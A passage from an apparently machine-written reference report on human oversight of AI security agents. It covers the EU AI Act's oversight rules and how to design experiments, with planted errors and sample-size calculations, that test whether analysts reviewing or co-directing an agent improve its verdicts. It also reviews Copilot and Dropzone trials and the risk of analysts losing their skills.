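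### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

The industry guidance that Zeltser draws on, which is not legally binding, recommends starting with narrow permissions. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, advises that an agent that summarises email should not be able to send or delete it. SANS calls for clearly defined permissions and human oversight of critical operations, but leaves each organisation to decide which operations are critical.

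*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The article doesn't generally require approval before each action, except that for certain remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agent that acts without prior approval could therefore comply if people can supervise and stop it effectively.

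Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and most SOC tools probably aren't among them. A system can qualify as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude tools used solely for cybersecurity from the critical infrastructure entry. Examples include systems that help detect unauthorised access or suspicious email addresses.

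McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), which summarises the guidelines, lists cybersecurity monitoring of energy grid networks as outside the category. A system that looks for anomalies in a grid's operating data to monitor its stability or shutdown procedures is inside the category if the operator is officially designated as critical. A product that does both would call for careful legal advice, because it isn't used solely for cybersecurity. The exclusion also applies only to the infrastructure entry, so a security tool with another listed use could still be high-risk.

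A system can also qualify as high-risk under product safety law if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. According to *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026), the draft guidance names AI used for cybersecurity as potentially in scope under this route. Software that protects a railway's control system might qualify this way, though an ordinary SOC agent would not.

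None of these duties applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The guidelines are non-binding, and Secure Privacy expects the final version by the end of 2026 (*EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, 2026).

A hospital's security agent could therefore cut off a patient monitor and still fall outside Article 14 of the AI Act, unless the agent is part of a regulated product. Other laws may apply to the hospital, but it shouldn't rely on the Act to determine which of the agent's actions need a person's approval.

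## Testing whether human intervention changes the result

Approval rules determine when an agent has to wait for a person. To find out whether the person's answer improves the result, a team has to compare its results with and without people in the workflow, on cases where it knows the right answer.

### Why the usual figures don't settle it

Many SOCs can easily count how often analysts approve an agent's work, but when the agent is usually right, the approval rate barely distinguishes careful review from no review. If the agent is right 98% of the time, an analyst who judges every report perfectly approves 98% of them, while one who approves everything without reading it approves 100%.

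Speed also doesn't show whether incidents ended with the right verdict, because an incident can be closed quickly but wrongly. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) compared adopters of Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security teams, with a control group. Three months after adoption, the adopters' average time to resolve an incident was 30% lower than the control group's, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

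People's own impressions can be far off. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports that novices who used Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but they finished 5 minutes ahead of the control group. The true saving was probably larger than 5 minutes, because many people in the control group gave up early. Even so, few managers would guess from a satisfaction survey that perceived and actual savings could differ so much.

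An override rate, like the rejection rates for Claude Code's prompts and plans, doesn't show whether the human decisions were correct. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 verdicts wrong, and two analysts each overturn 100 verdicts. The first overturns 80 wrong verdicts and 20 right ones, which reduces the errors from 100 to 40. The second overturns verdicts at random, 10 of them wrong and 90 right, which raises the errors to 180. Both have an override rate of 10%, so someone has to check each override against the right answer to tell whether the analyst improved the results.

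### Four ways of handling the same cases

The following test is this reference's own. It puts the same cases through four arrangements, or arms:

| Arm | What happens | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | The agent investigates and gives a verdict | Shows what people add or spoil |
| Person alone | An analyst starts from the raw alert, without the agent | Shows whether the agent helps, and what analysts can do unaided |
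| Reviewing | An analyst accepts, edits or rejects the finished report | Shows the value of judging results |
| Co-directing | An analyst can change the plan and redirect the searches, then judges the result | Shows the value of steering |

The first two arms are necessary, though teams will be tempted to leave them out. Without the machine-alone arm, an analyst who approves everything looks as accurate as the agent. The person-alone arm shows whether seeing the agent's verdict made analysts miss something they would otherwise have noticed, as it did in Bono's phishing trial.

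An analyst shouldn't see the same case twice, so the team can divide its analysts and its cases into three groups each. Each group of analysts works alone on one group of cases, reviews the workflow's outputs on another, and co-directs the analysis on the third. The pairings rotate so that every case goes through all three arms. The order of the arms should also vary, since people learn as they go.

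The agent must be the same in every arm. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) is a good model, as it gave 16 people a spreadsheet agent they could steer and an equally capable version that made its changes and then summarised them. Standing instructions also need care, because the analysts in the study by Banstola and colleagues steered mostly by editing them. If the edited instructions also ran in the reviewing arm, the "reviewers" would already have helped to direct the analysis.

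Reviewers should have as much time available as co-directors. Otherwise, an advantage for co-direction may only reflect the extra minutes.

### Planting the errors

Real errors are too rare, and too hard to confirm, to supply enough cases. The team therefore plants its own. It should plant each one in the agent's run, not just in the final report, because a co-director has to be able to catch it before a report exists. In the forwarding-rule incident, the seeded errors could look like this:

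| Type of error | What the team plants | What counts as catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The plan covers one mailbox, though a second forwards to the same address | Someone extends the search to other mailboxes |
| Missing evidence | The mail-log search covers the wrong day and finds nothing | Someone notices the gap or reruns the search |
| Wrong verdict | The agent finds the rule that forwards invoices but labels it harmless | Someone changes the verdict and cites the rule |

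The agent may recover from some planted errors without help. Before crediting human intervention, the team must therefore subtract the catch rate of the agent working alone from the catch rate with human intervention.

Most test cases should contain no planted error, so that the test can measure how often reviewers make correct work worse. Errors should also be fairly rare, because reviewers who find a mistake in every second report will check more carefully than they usually do.

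Someone outside the test should keep a list of the planted errors, block any response action that depends on one, and correct the records afterwards. Analysts should know that the team plants errors, but not when. The people who score the results shouldn't know which arm a case came from.

### A first judgement before the machine's answer

In half of the reviewing cases, the analyst should look at the raw alert and record a provisional verdict before opening the agent's report. The scorer can then see when the report helped the analyst correct a wrong verdict and when it misled them into abandoning a right one.

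Asking for this judgement also changes behaviour. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI system's recommendation if they have to decide before seeing it. That is a reason to adopt the step permanently, but if a SOC doesn't normally use it, a test that includes it in every case would make the SOC's usual performance look better than it is. If the team includes the step in only half the cases, it can measure the benefit and decide whether it is worth the extra minute or two.

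### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | Planted errors that someone corrected, as a share of those planted |
| Correct overrides | Wrong machine verdicts that a person changed to the right one |
| Harmful overrides | Right machine verdicts that a person changed to a wrong one |
| Missed attacks | Real or simulated attacks closed as harmless, as a share of all attacks |
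| Changed paths | Investigations in which a person's input added, dropped or reordered a search |
| Analyst minutes | All the time people spent, including recovery from interruptions |

Agents vary from one run to the next, so some paths would differ even without human input. Running the machine-alone arm twice shows how much they differ. A changed path is also only a sign that analysts influenced the analysis. If half the paths change but the verdicts get no better, their input has not helped.

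Harmful overrides matter more as the agent improves. Suppose reviewers correct 40% of wrong verdicts and spoil 2% of right ones, while co-directors correct 60% and spoil 4%. The number of wrong verdicts left in 1,000 cases depends on how often the machine errs:

| Machine's error rate | Machine alone | Reviewing | Co-directing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 136 | 112 |
| 10% | 100 | 78 | 76 |
| 2% | 20 | 32 | 47 |

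At a 20% error rate, co-direction is clearly best. At 2%, both human roles leave more errors than the machine alone would, even though the analysts are just as skilled. People probably object less often when errors are rare, whether the machine is right or wrong, which is a reason to plant errors at close to the real rate if the team has the resources.

The table also treats all errors alike, so the team should report missed attacks separately and not let a total hide them.

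### How many cases

Suppose the team wants to tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 40%. The usual formula for the number of seeded cases in each arm is

*n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² / (a − b)²*

where *a* and *b* are the two catch rates and *m* is their average. The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does exist. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4,

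*n = (1.386 + 0.583)² / 0.04 = 96.9*

so each arm needs about 97 seeded cases. Smaller differences need far more:

| Catch rates to tell apart | Seeded cases per arm | All cases per arm, if 20% are seeded | All cases per arm, if 5% are seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 23 | 115 | 460 |
| 40% and 60% | 97 | 485 | 1,940 |
| 40% and 50% | 388 | 1,940 | 7,760 |

If 20% of cases are seeded and each case takes 10 minutes on average, the three arms that involve people would take about 243 hours, or 24 hours for each of ten analysts. If 5% are seeded, they would take 970 hours. A team could spread that over several months by mixing test cases into normal work.

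The formula assumes that every decision is independent, but decisions by the same analyst are correlated because some analysts are more careful than others. If ten analysts each judge about ten seeded cases per arm, and the correlation between decisions by the same person is 0.1, the required sample size rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 185 per arm. Using the same cases in every arm reduces the required sample size, because differences in case difficulty largely cancel out.

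The figure of 97 also covers all error types combined, so a team that wants an equally firm answer for scope errors alone needs 97 scope errors. The team should choose its main comparison in advance, probably reviewing against co-directing, because four arms allow six comparisons and one of them may show a large difference by chance.

A small SOC with only 30 seeded cases per arm can detect a very large difference, such as 32% against 68%, but finding no difference would not rule out a smaller one.

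### Microsoft's Security Copilot trials

In the best-known experiments on AI assistance for security analysts, Edelman and colleagues gave half of their participants Microsoft's Defender security platform with Copilot and the other half Defender alone. They tested 149 novices in October 2023 and 147 professionals between December 2023 and January 2024. The participants answered questions about scripts, an incident report and the right response, then wrote a summary of the incident. One of the two simulated attacks resembled the forwarding-rule case, with a compromised mailbox and new inbox rules.

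| Result | Novices without Copilot | Novices with Copilot | Professionals without Copilot | Professionals with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 15 | 7.15 | 9.67 | 9.07 | 9.74 |
| Key facts in the summary, out of 15 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |

Professionals using Copilot were 7% more accurate and 22% faster overall. The only clear gain in accuracy was on the questions about scripts. On the response questions, they took about 26% longer to reach nearly the same accuracy, partly because Copilot was slow to open. Even so, 97% wanted to use it again for the same task.

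Novices with Copilot scored almost as well as professionals with it, and better than professionals without it. This suggests that Copilot accounted for much of the novices' performance, but the study didn't test Copilot alone to confirm it. It is also unclear how much participants contributed to the summaries. They could paste in Copilot's text unchanged, and novices with Copilot included more key facts than professionals with it. The professionals may have cut useful facts, or sensibly left out minor ones. They also included fewer facts than novices when neither group had Copilot, so they may just have written less. Scoring Copilot's unedited summary would have helped to separate these explanations.

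A language model graded the summaries by checking them for 15 facts. It had no instructions to look for unsupported claims, so a summary with seven of those facts and five invented claims could get the same content score as one with only the seven facts.

The estimate of the novices' gain also depended on the analysis. Edelman and colleagues put it at 35% after revising which participants they excluded. Edelman's slides, *Selected Copilot Experiments* (2024), give 44% for what appears to be the same trial, probably from an earlier analysis.

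Microsoft (2024), which sells Copilot, says its own Office of the Chief Economist conducted the research. It acknowledges as a limit that the tasks closely matched Copilot's abilities, and asks whether Copilot is as good at "figuring out what needs figuring out". The researchers had largely filled that organising role themselves by telling participants which questions to answer.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports a later trial with the same two-arm design, in which Copilot made IT administrators 34.5% more accurate and cut their time by 29.8%. These trials are good evidence that people did better with the 2023 and 2024 versions of Copilot than without them, but they don't show whether people improved on Copilot's answers or caught its mistakes.

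### The Cloud Security Alliance benchmark

In July and August 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, tested a more autonomous product, the alert-investigation agent Dropzone AI. The CSA's report, *Beyond the Hype* (2025), compares analysts who used the agent with analysts who worked manually. A CSA press release from October 2025 says the study randomly assigned 148 people to the two groups. Each person investigated an alert about a storage bucket on Amazon's cloud and one about failed logins to a Microsoft account system.

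| Alert | Correct with Dropzone | Correct without | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage bucket | 97% | 68% | 45% |
| Failed logins | 85% | 63% | 61% |

The accuracy figures come from CSA's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) and measure whether analysts correctly decided that a case needed further action. CSA's headline claim of "22–29% more accurate" therefore refers to percentage points. The press release matches the two gains with the wrong alerts, and Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the manual group much higher scores, 86% and 81%. Only the figures in the table fit CSA's headline.

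Virtualization Review reports that both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, and takes this as a sign that the agent did not create false assurance. But the manual group was wrong about a third of the time, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy with or without AI.

CSA also scored each investigation against seven expected steps. Completeness fell by 29% from the first alert to the second in the manual group and by 16% in the Dropzone group. CSA attributes these declines to fatigue, but the second alert may have been harder to investigate fully, and two cases may be too few to tire an analyst.

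Dropzone supported the project, though CSA says the company had no influence on the content. The gains are large enough that the agent very probably helped on these two alerts. But CSA's accounts don't describe an arm in which the agent worked alone or any planted mistakes, so they don't show whether analysts improved its verdicts. Analysts made the verdicts slightly worse if the agent alone was right 99% of the time, but better if it was right 80% of the time. The study also didn't separate people who accepted the agent's report from those who redirected the agent, so designers can't use it to choose between the two roles.

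### The nearest comparisons of reviewing and co-directing

No published experiment appears to compare reviewing with co-directing in security work, and there is little evidence even about review alone. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* found only one directly relevant result, in which ten expert reviewers accepted deceptive threat reports as genuine at the same rate as authentic ones.

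The closest comparison comes from a study of humanitarian negotiation. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, asked 800 people to prepare for a negotiation using 15 case documents. One group had no AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot. A third received a finished AI analysis, organised under headings that professional negotiators use. The fourth started with only the headings and chose which parts the AI should develop.

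People with AI covered more of the important points than people without it, and both groups with headings did better than the chatbot group. Coverage did not detectably differ between people who received the finished analysis and people who directed it, but those who directed it asked for a wider range of analysis and found the task less effortful. People rarely made requests to check or challenge the AI's analysis.

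The lower effort is encouraging, since the obvious objection to co-direction is that it takes more effort. The equal coverage is only weak evidence against co-direction in a SOC, because the participants had little local knowledge to add. They were members of the public, and the case material was in documents the AI could use. A fair test in security should use cases from the analysts' own organisation, with the local facts left in.

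*Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025) uses nearly the same four arms proposed here, in a simulated spill response, but its comparison of review with joint work is unfair. In the review arm, one commander could only accept or reject a complete plan, and a rejection sent the AI agents back to the start. Three experts worked with the agents throughout the joint arm, so any advantage for joint work could come from the two extra people.

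A security contest shows why the machine-alone arm is necessary. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, in a 24-hour capture-the-flag event, in which teams solve security puzzles to find hidden strings of text. The researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same 17 new puzzles. The best agent would have come second, for about $96. Human teams often got less from their AI assistant because they wrote poor prompts or left out context.

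That agent was the best of 12 configurations, and people solving a puzzle learn immediately when their answer is correct, unlike analysts reviewing a security alert. Still, a person who steers badly can make an agent perform worse than it would alone. Tang and colleagues found that some puzzles were hard for agents but manageable for people, and they recommend letting the agent run by itself with occasional human steering. They did not test that arrangement as a separate arm.

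### What practitioners worry about

SOC staff have reasons to want such tests. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Older studies of SOCs found that staff worried mainly about false alarms, but these practitioners worried more about missing a real attack because someone had trusted a language model too much.

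They mostly attributed over-reliance to human factors, including time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine is involved in the decision. One manager said over-reliance could develop without anyone choosing it, because when the tool works well, people skip a review and then skip it again. A few admitted they didn't always check a model's output themselves.

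Participants proposed safeguards including human verification, approval by two people, a second model to check the first, explanations with sources, awareness training, and giving the model more of the organisation's own data. Many of these had not been put into practice. Almost everyone mentioned having models retrieve relevant documents before answering, but only one person reported using this. One participant doubted that explanations would help, because a model can produce a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer.

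A majority also wanted models to err towards false alarms. That would reduce missed attacks if analysts had time to examine the extra alerts, but it could recreate the overload that led SOCs to automate.

These are perceptions, and the researchers did not measure how often anyone missed an attack. But most of the safeguards would be easy to test. For example, a team could run the reviewing arm with and without source citations to see whether the citations help analysts catch more of the seeded errors.

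### Losing the skill to intervene

One practitioner feared that SOCs would raise a generation of analysts who couldn't work without language models. "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper on industrial automation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, made the underlying argument. Designers automate as much of a job as they can and leave the rest to people. The operators then spend their time monitoring, which is tiring, and no longer practise the work itself. But they still have to take over when the machine fails, often in an unusual situation, so they need more training than before.

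When an agent handles a SOC's routine investigations, analysts lose the practice that taught them what a normal login or mail rule looks like. They need that knowledge to notice a missing search when reviewing, or to suggest a better one when co-directing. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) similarly warns that doctors may gradually become less able to act as a real check on a diagnostic system. Neither argument establishes whether, or how fast, analysts' skills decline in a particular team.

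A team can find out by permanently running a small version of the person-alone arm. Each analyst might investigate four cases a month without the agent, starting from the raw alert so that they have to decide what to examine. The cases need known answers and similar difficulty, and the team should retire each one before analysts recognise it.

With ten analysts, this produces 120 cases a quarter. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% takes about 82 cases in each period, before any allowance for repeated decisions by the same people, so a team of this size could detect such a fall from one quarter to the next. The team couldn't assess individual analysts this way, because each would need more than 20 months to complete 82 cases. At 20 minutes a case, the work takes the whole team about 13 hours a month and also gives the analysts some practice.

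Comparing analysts' accuracy with and without the agent can show whether they are losing skill. If accuracy with the agent stays high while unaided accuracy falls, the agent's help is masking a loss of skill that the team will discover during an outage or an attack that the agent misinterprets. New recruits need separate tracking because they may never have worked without an agent. If their unaided accuracy stays flat, it may be because they never acquired the skill.
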